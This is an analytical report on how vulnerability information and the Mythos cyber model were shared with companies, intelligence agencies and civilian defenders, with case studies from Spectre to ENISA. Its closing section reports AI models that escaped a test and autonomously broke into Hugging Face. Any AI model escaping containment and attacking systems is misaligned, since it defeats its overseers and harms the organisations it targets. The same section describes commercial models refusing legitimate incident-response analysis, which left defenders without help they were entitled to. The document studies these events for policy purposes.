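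Intel (2018) said in a letter to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users, first those developing the fixes and then customers who had to test and install them. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws leaked first. Intel argued that telling infrastructure operators would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It thought the risk to industrial equipment was low because such machines rarely run outside code, and it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

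This explanation is partly persuasive, since US agencies could not have rewritten Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. But Intel had still not briefed them by 3 January, so its plan would have given them six days' notice at most, after the companies had worked on the problem for half a year. The lack of known attacks was weak reassurance. Sri Sridharan of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity told the Senate that attackers could have used the flaws undetected for 20 years.

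Intel also overlooked the role agencies play in telling everyone else how to respond to a disclosure. DHS's emergency team first directed people to an advisory stating that only replacing the chip would fully remove the flaws. It later told users to install patches instead. More notice might have prevented that mistake. Some operators also needed time. Manion warned that those running industrial and safety-critical systems should not install the updates without significant testing.

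The late notice also hurt some companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce almost at once that their cloud customers were largely protected. The technology chief of Joyent, a smaller cloud provider owned by Samsung, complained that others "had a six-month head start". DigitalOcean, another cloud company, was still testing a fix on 19 January. The volunteers behind FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, heard about the flaws only in late December, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*, and could not estimate when their patches would be ready. Intel had good technical reasons to tell the biggest cloud companies first, because their fixes protected the most people, but this also gave them an advantage over competitors.

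Even after months of secrecy, several repairs caused new problems. Some of Intel's updates made computers unstable, and some Windows updates stopped machines with AMD chips from starting. One early fix for Windows 7 accidentally let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed these problems partly on the complexity of the flaws and partly on the short notice some companies got.

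Nobody found evidence that a recipient had misused the information. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who ran a security company, called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because the authorities there monitor such communications. Williams was inferring this, and Alibaba called any suggestion that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless". If Williams was right, telling companies first did not keep the secret from governments, and meant that a foreign government might learn of the flaws before the American one did.

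Staff at a listed company can also profit from a secret flaw, because they may hold shares whose price depends on the secret. Intel's chief executive sold shares and options worth millions of dollars on 29 November 2017, when the flaws were still secret. Two senators asked the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to *Senators Urge SEC, DOJ to Investigate Intel CEO’s Stock Sales*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. Their letter was not a finding of wrongdoing.

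### What the Senate hearing changed

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the Spectre and Meltdown flaws on 11 July 2018. Intel declined to send a witness. The chairman, John Thune, said the committee had confirmed that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei also had early notice, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

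Thune also said that IBM was the only company to report contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* (2018). In the same article, Arm's witness, Joyce Kim, says her company did notify the government before publication, which is hard to reconcile with Thune's statement. According to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018), however, she testified that Arm told some customers within ten days of learning about the flaws but did not tell officials, because the situation was so unusual.

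No company had broken a rule by not telling the government about the flaws. AMD noted in its own letter to Congress that reporting them was voluntary, according to SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal* (2018). Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to explore ways to require government suppliers to notify DHS promptly, while Thune preferred to avoid legislation.

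Manion called the companies' process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and the largest providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks, and that the delay before DHS heard about the flaws was "probably too long". CERT/CC usually notifies more organisations than Intel and its partners did, and accepts the higher risk of leaks.

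Manion also took the companies' main difficulty seriously. A multinational that tells the US government about a flaw early has to explain why it did not tell the German, Japanese or Chinese governments. Governments are customers and regulators, and some of them also hack computer systems. Manion suggested that vendors could choose governments they trusted to keep the embargo and to use the information only for defence. Microsoft already gave qualified governments five days' advance notice, but Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days before their planned disclosure, so that notice would have come too late.

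The criticism had some effect even without a new law. Thune noted that when researchers discovered further variants of the flaws, several companies told the government more than a month before publication. Companies could therefore tell the government earlier, and political pressure was enough to make them do it, but they remained free to stop. The DHS cyber teams that had learned about Spectre from the news became part of CISA in November 2018. CISA is the agency that Anthropic briefed on Mythos without giving it access.

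### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft tells security firms about software flaws before it tells the public, through its Active Protections Program (MAPP). The firms get the details of a flaw shortly before the patch comes out, so that their products can recognise an attack from the first day. Although they cannot repair Windows, they are useful because customers take time to install patches. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a post promoting one of its security products, reports that 38% of critical exposures are still unpatched after five days.

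The programme had a confirmed breach in 2012. Microsoft released a patch on Tuesday 13 March, and two days later it learned that attack code for the same flaw was public. Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match the details partners had received. According to SecurityWeek, the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's own response centre, which narrowed the search for the leak's source. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP update* that the Chinese security firm Hangzhou DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it.

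The damage was limited because a patch already existed and the public code could only crash a machine, not take it over. The contract let Microsoft punish the partner, but by then the code was public. Microsoft also tightened its controls, though it gave few details.

The 2025 case did far more harm, but less is certain about it. At a hacking contest in Berlin that May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's analysis showed Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, and the attackers then got around the patch, so Microsoft had to issue a stronger one. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that the attacks compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile.

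Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, suspected a leak from MAPP because of the timing. He explained in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* that partners receive their first details two weeks before a patch, in this case about 24 June. The attacks looked suspicious because they began after that date and a day before the patch. But this evidence is circumstantial, since the researcher had already shown in May that the attack was possible, and skilled hackers sometimes find the same flaw independently.

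Microsoft investigated, and in July it limited what some partners receive. The limits apply in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). China is one of those countries. Affected firms now get a general written description instead of sample attack code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025).

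In 2012, Microsoft removed one firm from its information-sharing list for breaking a contract. In 2025, it changed its criterion and restricted every firm whose government could demand the information, whether or not the firm had done anything wrong. The new criterion addresses a weakness that no contract can fix, since a confidentiality agreement cannot override a firm's legal duty to its own government. It also disadvantages honest Chinese security firms and their customers, who may now get weaker protection in the first days after a patch.

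### EternalBlue and the cost of keeping a flaw

For about five years, the NSA exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Its exploit, EternalBlue, could take over a computer without anyone clicking on anything, so malicious software that used it could spread from machine to machine by itself. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the exploit had produced extraordinarily valuable intelligence. They also described internal debate about whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

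The NSA then lost control of it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files so that they could demand payment. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

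Hospitals were among the victims. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. The trusts could have protected themselves by installing the March patch or setting up their firewalls properly. The NSA's late warning did some good, because it gave defenders 59 days to install the patch before the attack. If the agency had reported the flaw years earlier, defenders would have had much longer, and fewer machines would have been exposed when the exploit became public.

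This is the strongest case against sharing flaws with government, though it involves only one type of agency. The NSA had skilled staff and strict secrecy, but it still failed to keep the flaws it held from being stolen. The theft was much more harmful because the NSA had been keeping the flaws for its own use. A defensive agency that lost its list of flaws would also do harm, but it would have been trying to get each flaw repaired as soon as possible, so fewer old ones would be left to steal.

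### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

The theft increased pressure on the government to explain how it chooses which flaws to keep. On 15 November 2017 the White House published a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration. The Washington Times (2017) called it the first public explanation of how the government makes these decisions. An "equity" here is an agency's interest in the outcome, such as protecting its own computers or continuing to collect intelligence. The process has the following steps:

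1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, specialists from those agencies discuss the options.
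4. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. It includes intelligence and defence agencies as well as civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.
5. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public.

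The board considers how widely people use the product, how easily attackers could find and exploit the flaw, and how much damage they could do. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers possible harm to American companies and to relations with allies.

The process includes civilian defenders in the decision, which a company's private choice of partners does not do. But it has large gaps. Agreements with foreign partners or private companies can restrict what the government discloses, so an agency that buys an exploit under a confidentiality contract may not be free to report the flaw. The deliberations are secret, and the process rests on executive policy, which any administration could change "with the stroke of a pen", as the policy analyst Andi Wilson put it in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure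 policy* (2017). Senators introduced a bill in May 2017 to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

The available figures are hard to interpret. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage gives a minor bug the same weight as the flaw behind EternalBlue, and the flaws an agency most wants to keep are likely to be the most dangerous. According to a later unclassified report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in an earlier year and kept secret. The report did not give the number still secret. The ten late disclosures suggest that the yearly reviews have some effect.

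The process matters for access to AI models because an agency with a model like Mythos could find far more flaws than its specialists do now, and there might be too many to keep discussing case by case. Before giving such a model to an intelligence agency, a developer could ask the agency to report flaws to the software's vendor by default. The agency might well refuse, but the developer would learn something about its motive by asking.

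### China's rule on reporting flaws

Since 1 September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required the maker of a flawed product to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The regulation also forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

The two-day deadline applies to the product's maker. The rule only encourages others who find flaws to report them, but in practice they can face pressure to do so. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source program that a huge number of other products rely on, and followed normal coordinated disclosure by telling the foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not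 told the government promptly.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, traced a route for the reports from the ministry's database, through China's national computer emergency centre, to the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service behind many Chinese hacking campaigns. Microsoft had written in 2022 that the rule was probably why Chinese groups used more zero-days in the year after it took effect.

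The evidence shows how hackers could obtain the flaws, but it does not link a particular report to a particular attack. State hackers also had other reasons to use more zero-days in those years, including better tools and a growing market for exploits. Even so, the rule is a good reason for a vendor to ask which government can compel a partner to disclose a flaw. Under a company-first policy without this check, a flaw may reach an intelligence service through a private firm.

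### The European Union's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has also required companies to report some flaws to public bodies. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

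Dozens of security experts had objected to the draft in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that government bodies across Europe would build a live list of unpatched flaws, which spies might use and criminals might steal. They also thought researchers would become less willing to report flaws to companies. The experts wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack. They proposed that companies report a flaw only after a fix was available, and within 72 hours of that point.

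The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what companies have to reveal and how widely it is shared. The early warning need not contain technical details of the flaw, and the 72-hour notification need only include general information about it. The national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries for security reasons. In exceptional cases, ENISA gets only a general description until the danger of sharing more has passed.

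The most important difference from China's rule is that the EU requires a report only when somebody is already exploiting the flaw, while China collects flaws that attackers may never have heard of. A leak from the EU system would therefore reveal a flaw that at least one attacker already knows. It could still do serious harm, since many others might exploit the flaw before a patch exists. The EU's duty is too new for anyone to know whether the safeguards work.

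The EU rules offer developers deciding who gets a model an option between silence and full disclosure. A defensive agency can be told that a problem exists and which products it affects, without being told how to exploit it. This information would have helped DHS prepare its advice in January 2018. But an agency would still need working access to the model to search its own systems for new flaws.

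### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists faced a similar choice over two studies of H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but kills many of those it infects. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Health agencies wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Others worried that the papers would help someone make a dangerous strain.

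In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government planned to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them. Under this proposal, early access would depend on need and would in principle be open to public laboratories as much as to companies.

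The plan quickly ran into problems. Nobody had settled who would decide which scientists qualified, or who would hold the papers. Those who most needed the details included laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating, some of which had supplied the samples that flu research depends on. American export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to share the details with selected foreigners while keeping them from everyone else. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because no workable system for limited sharing could be set up quickly.

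On 30 March the advisory board reversed its position after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The revisions and new information had persuaded most members that the risks were lower and the benefits greater than they had first thought. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

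The board's original idea depended on a system for restricted sharing that did not exist, and the government could not create one while the journals waited. The board did not conclude that restricted sharing is always wrong. An AI developer's task is easier in one respect, because it can withdraw access to a model, which is impossible with a published paper. But a developer still needs criteria, a way to check applicants and someone to decide disputes, and these are much easier to set up before it has a model to restrict.

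### Comparing companies and governments as first recipients

| Case | First recipient | Reason for the choice | Leak or misuse | Who was harmed by late notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Chip makers, then large technology companies | They could build and install fixes | Public six days early; no evidence of misuse | Smaller cloud firms, FreeBSD and DHS | Companies told the government earlier about later variants |
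| MAPP, 2012 | Security firms | They could block attacks before users patched | Confirmed breach by one partner | No group identified | Expulsion and tighter controls |
| MAPP and SharePoint, 2025 | Security firms | As above | Suspected leak, not proven | Organisations attacked before a working patch | Less detail for firms in countries with reporting duties |
| EternalBlue, to 2017 | The NSA | It obtained the flaw and used it for intelligence | Theft, then use in WannaCry | Hospitals and others with unpatched machines | Patch, then a published charter |
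| China's rule, from 2021 | A government ministry | The law requires it | A route to state hackers; no specific attack proven | Uncertain | Microsoft's 2025 limits |
| EU rule, from 2026 | National response teams and ENISA | To warn other defenders | None established | Too early to tell | Limits on detail and on forwarding |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Selected scientists (planned) | Need to know | None known | Laboratories watching for mutations, had the plan gone ahead | Full publication |

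The software cases are strong evidence for telling a product's owner about a flaw early, but much weaker evidence for favoring companies in general. A rule that put every company ahead of every agency would have included Hangzhou DPTech and excluded DHS's response team, which had no leaks that Manion knew of.

Whether a recipient is public or private appears to matter less than what it does with flaws and who can force it to hand them over. The NSA kept EternalBlue because it was useful for spying. Chinese security firms became a risk partly because their government collects flaws. A defensive mission does not guarantee good security, though. In early 2024, intruders got into two of CISA's systems through flaws in remote-access software.

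A developer could therefore apply the same tests to companies and agencies: whether the recipient can fix the flaw or warn those at risk, whether it also carries out attacks, whether any law requires it to share what it learns, and how well it has kept secrets before. By these tests, CISA would have a good claim to early warning, while the NSA would need firm limits on what it could keep.

Early access to a model stays valuable for longer than early knowledge of a flaw. A secret about one flaw loses most of its value once people install the patch, so there is then little reason to continue an embargo. A model keeps finding new flaws for as long as someone can use it, so whoever receives it first gains a continuing advantage, and choosing the wrong recipient does more damage the longer the choice stands. The head start that Joyent complained about lasted six months and concerned one family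 of flaws. A defender left out of a programme like Glasswing falls behind on every flaw the model finds, until the developer lets it in or releases something comparable.

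## Which public defenders were left out, and why

CISA was left out for about nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, and the European Union's cyber agency for about five months. American states that asked to join the developers' programmes got briefings and help with ordinary models. Anthropic chose its partners, but the White House, US export rules and public bodies' own lack of staff and money also helped keep those bodies from using Mythos.

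### CISA's wait for access

By 21 April, according to Axios, organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly using it to find exploitable flaws in their own networks, while CISA had received only a briefing from Anthropic. The agency also had a small part in the government's response to the new models. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early calls between technology companies and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. One source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game", and another said Andersen had little influence.

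A White House official said CISA was not yet using Mythos but that access was "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Officials were considering having CISA use the model to scan other federal agencies' networks. On 17 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency had been using the full model for about a week. It therefore got access around 10 June, some 64 days after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

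Three people told Reuters that CISA was using the model to scan government code for flaws, according to a 6 July story that NDTV republished as *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. One of them said the scans were the work of the Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across government. Two said the scans had already found a large number of flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were. CISA evidently had people who could run the model within a month of getting it, but nobody outside government knows whether agencies fixed the flaws. Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, noted that almost nothing about the work was on the record.

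Most of this timeline comes from unnamed sources. Both June reports came from Nextgov/FCW, so they may share sources. The dates are still fairly reliable, because many officials would know whether an agency could use a model, and the accounts from Axios, Nextgov/FCW and Reuters are consistent.

Unnamed sources are much weaker evidence of why CISA had to wait. A federal official annoyed with the White House may not know what Anthropic decided and may want someone to blame. Anthropic and CISA declined to comment in April, so the public does not know whether Anthropic refused the agency's request for the model or the agency never asked. The dates of any request and reply would be more useful than another anonymous account of motives.

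### Possible reasons for the delay

Anthropic was probably not trying to keep Mythos away from civilian agencies, because it was promoting Mythos to them. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reports that in early May Anthropic briefed the agencies' chief information officers (CIOs), who run federal computer systems, because the White House had not given them guidance. This weakens the simplest explanation for CISA's exclusion, which is that Anthropic did not want it among the first users. Still, Anthropic's selection criterion favoured the makers of critical software, and it may have thought a briefing was enough for an agency that mainly advises others.

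There is better evidence that the White House prolonged the wait. Five people described frustration with ONCD to Nextgov/FCW. One said that the office had largely prevented agencies' technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models, that many CIOs were "arbitrarily blocked", and that there was a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD, was already among the officials negotiating civilian access in April. So by May, a civilian agency probably could not just accept an offer from Anthropic.

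Another of the five gave a milder account, saying that ONCD had lobbied for wider access in some cases and that some CIOs were keener on Mythos than others. The complaints were also about federal agencies in general in the weeks after the launch. They help explain why CISA waited until June, but they don't explain much about why it was missing from the list on 7 April.

The dispute with the Pentagon may be more relevant to the original list. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products was suspended only 12 days before the launch. Anthropic probably planned much of Glasswing in the preceding weeks, when a civilian agency would have had trouble accepting the model. Confusion continued after the suspension. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) described the White House staying silent after it lost in court, while agencies asked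 for the new tools. Still, the order also applied to the NSA, which reportedly had Mythos in April.

CISA's staff losses are another possible cause. The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and an industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. These problems might have made CISA slow to request a model, agree to terms or find a team to use it. But CISA was scanning code soon after it got access in June, when its plan to hire more than 300 people was only weeks old. A staff shortage is therefore unlikely to have ruled out access in April.

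The administration's proposed cuts to CISA, which included as many as 766 jobs, were for the next budget year. They could not have reduced the agency's capacity in April, but they may have weakened its standing in Washington. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associated CISA with a former director's claim that the 2020 election was the most secure ever held. If that is right, the same hostility may explain both CISA's loss of staff and its loss of influence over AI policy.

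A developer could also have doubted CISA's ability to safeguard what it was given. On 19 May House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Andersen about reports that CISA had left login credentials exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The credentials were for several of the agency's internal systems and for powerful accounts on Amazon's cloud service for government. Experts told the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) that the GitHub archive dated from November 2025 and looked like one person's working files. CISA said it had no indication that the incident had compromised sensitive data.

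The leak is a good reason to examine CISA's security, but it became public only in May, so it can't explain the April exclusion unless Anthropic knew about it earlier. It also didn't keep CISA out for long, since the agency had full access about three weeks after the letter.

The most likely account is that Anthropic left CISA off its first list for reasons it has not given, at a time when the president's order made civilian agencies difficult partners, and that the White House then prolonged CISA's wait. The White House's role is better documented than Anthropic's.

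### The NSA's early access

The NSA's reported access to Mythos in April counted against the idea that Anthropic distrusted government in general, and other reports suggested closer ties. A source told Axios that month that the model was also being used more widely in the Pentagon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos for offensive operations and help staff use it. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

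The newspaper's source said that Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. That does not establish that the NSA had used it to break into any network. But if the report about the engineers is right, Anthropic was giving hands-on help to an agency that attacks foreign networks, in the same month that the main civilian defence agency first got the model.

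The NSA may have come first because it had more skilled staff, secure systems or political influence, or because it asked sooner. Any of these would favour strong institutions over weak ones, whether public or private. The order of access also affected defence, because if the NSA had used Mythos to find a flaw in April and kept it secret, CISA could not have used the same model to find it.

### European and Indian agencies

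Britain was the exception among foreign governments, because UK AISI had the original Mythos for testing from the start. In April *Politico* asked eight European cyber authorities about their dealings with Anthropic. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had been in contact, and it had got no further than talks, according to heise's *Anthropic*. On the day Axios reported CISA's exclusion, the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called for "all relevant institutions" to have access so that the technology would not distort competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

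heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic repeatedly cited the risk of misuse when it limited access. That is a reason to keep the list short, but it does not explain leaving out a defensive agency such as ENISA. Relations were also poor. In May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A week later OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company was also contacting member states.

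The Commission met Anthropic four or five times and sent officials to San Francisco in late May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, European officials had little to bargain with, because the EU's AI Act has no mechanism to make an American company share a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that just before 1 June, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, making it the first EU agency allowed to do so.

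ENISA still could not use the model. Its spokesperson said access had "been offered but the conditions are still being agreed". CPO Magazine nevertheless counted the agency among the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to its partner list on 2 June, so being on that list is poor evidence that an organisation can use the model.

An American export order in June then hindered the talks over terms by barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but at first Mythos 5 was available only to approved US organisations. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA could use it only for defence and did not have the latest version, Mythos 5.1. An unnamed insider said UK AISI did not have it either.

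Anthropic's reluctance therefore seems to explain about the first eight weeks of ENISA's wait. The rest came from the negotiations and US policy. Neither side has published the terms they disagreed about, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or ENISA asked for too much.

India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, was in contention for Glasswing in June, and in November a senior official said it had recently received Anthropic's Mythos model. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that the agency was running only small experiments because it did not want to expose sensitive government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers. A developer that shares a model from its own servers keeps control of the model, but the recipient has to trust the developer with its data.

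| Public body | Earlier position | Access to a Mythos model | Source for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Not public | By April 2026 | Axios, unnamed sources |
| UK AISI | Not public | By April, for testing | Axios, citing British officials |
| CISA | Briefing in April | About 10 June | DiMolfetta, unnamed sources |
| ENISA | Offer in late May | By September | Techzine, Commission spokesperson |
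| CERT-In | In contention in June | By November | The Indian Express, unnamed official |

### State governments, small utilities and rural telecoms

In May senior security officials from more than a dozen US states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join projects that test the cyber abilities of new models. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) also reports that Senator Chuck Schumer complained to the Department of Homeland Security that the department had no effective plan for working with states and localities on AI threats. One state official told Jenkins (2026) that states might have six to nine months before hackers got frontier models.

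Anthropic responded with briefings, which more than 100 senior public-sector technology officials attended in May, and then with a support programme in June. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* explains that the programme covered models already on public sale and was separate from Glasswing. California and Texas joined the programme but did not get access to Mythos through it. On 3 September the Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit that supports state and local defenders, announced a pilot with OpenAI for states, localities and infrastructure operators.

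Any developer would struggle to admit the smallest defenders one by one. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* counts 156,000 public water systems in the United States, more than 97% of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. Many of these small systems have hardly any computing or security staff. Some towns and school districts have no dedicated security worker. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that the person in charge of computers may also be the school nurse.

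Mythos would have been of limited use to many of them. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, set out what a defender has to do with such a model in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026):

1. Run the model on the organisation's systems.
2. Validate the results, since some reported flaws may not be real.
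3. Decide which flaws to repair first.
4. Patch them across every affected machine.

Many organisations can't do all four, and the panel at which Garg spoke heard that rural and small telecom companies were especially exposed. A faster model helps with the first step but gives people more to do in the other three. Anthropic claimed that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 flaws within hours. Suppose one person needs half a day to validate each report and a day and a half to repair the flaw and test the fix. Forty reports would take that person 80 working days, or about four months, with no time for other work.

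Some state and local bodies knew this and were in no hurry to get frontier models, according to Axios. Chris Grove of Nozomi Networks warned that adding AI to poor security gives an organisation many more problems to solve. States with central, well-staffed security offices were in a better position but also had worries. In an April survey, 63% of state chief information security officers were not confident that their state could protect the data of its agencies and public universities, and 47% lacked confidence that they could fend off AI-enabled attacks.

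Federal agencies have a milder version of the same problem. One of the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW said Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to validate its findings and decide how to respond. In September, three months after CISA got the model, Andersen called the government's technical debt (its backlog of old systems and postponed repairs) "overwhelming" in The Record's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026).

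The attacks these bodies face don't necessarily depend on new flaws. On 30 November CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agents worked faster and reached more targets but used familiar methods on the same kinds of weakness. CISA advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch the riskiest flaws first and adopt stronger login checks. A small utility would probably gain more from staff who could do those things than from a model that finds zero-days.

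Lack of capacity is therefore a fair reason not to put a small town near the top of the list, but it doesn't justify leaving out the bodies that help small towns. CISA had a team for testing other agencies' security, and large states have their own security offices. Garg thought companies should not settle these questions alone, and wanted "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access so that they did not overlook critical organisations.

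### Open-source maintainers

Open-source projects did better than most public-interest defenders at getting access, because the foundations behind widely used software met Anthropic's criterion. The Center for Internet Security's *What States Need to Know About Mythos* (2026) notes that the Linux Foundation was in the first group.

A foundation's access doesn't reach every maintainer. Many projects have only a few volunteers, who could apply to Anthropic separately but might first learn of a flaw from someone else's Mythos report. Like a small state office, they would then have to validate and repair each flaw in whatever time they have. But they can fix the code themselves, which a water utility running a vendor's equipment usually can't.

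### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

Even defenders with skilled staff can find that a model won't do the work they need. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public download, had its own security team and servers when it discovered an intrusion in July 2026. It is not a public body, but a hospital or state agency investigating an attack could have run into the same obstacle.

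The intruder was an AI system working without human direction, and it left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a responder from an attacker.

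The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Hugging Face did not name the models that had failed, though a later account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test.

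Hugging Face could use the commercial models for ordinary work and had not been left off any list, but the models' safeguards screened its requests by content. Schemes such as OpenAI's TAC relax these safeguards for verified defenders, but a team that applies during an attack may not get approval in time. Hugging Face advised others to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own servers before an incident. This also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house, which addresses CERT-In's concern. A town without a security worker would find it very hard to follow that advice.

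In its disclosure, Hugging Face described the experience as a gap to plan for and said it was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. Others, including its chief executive, drew broader lessons. Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do.

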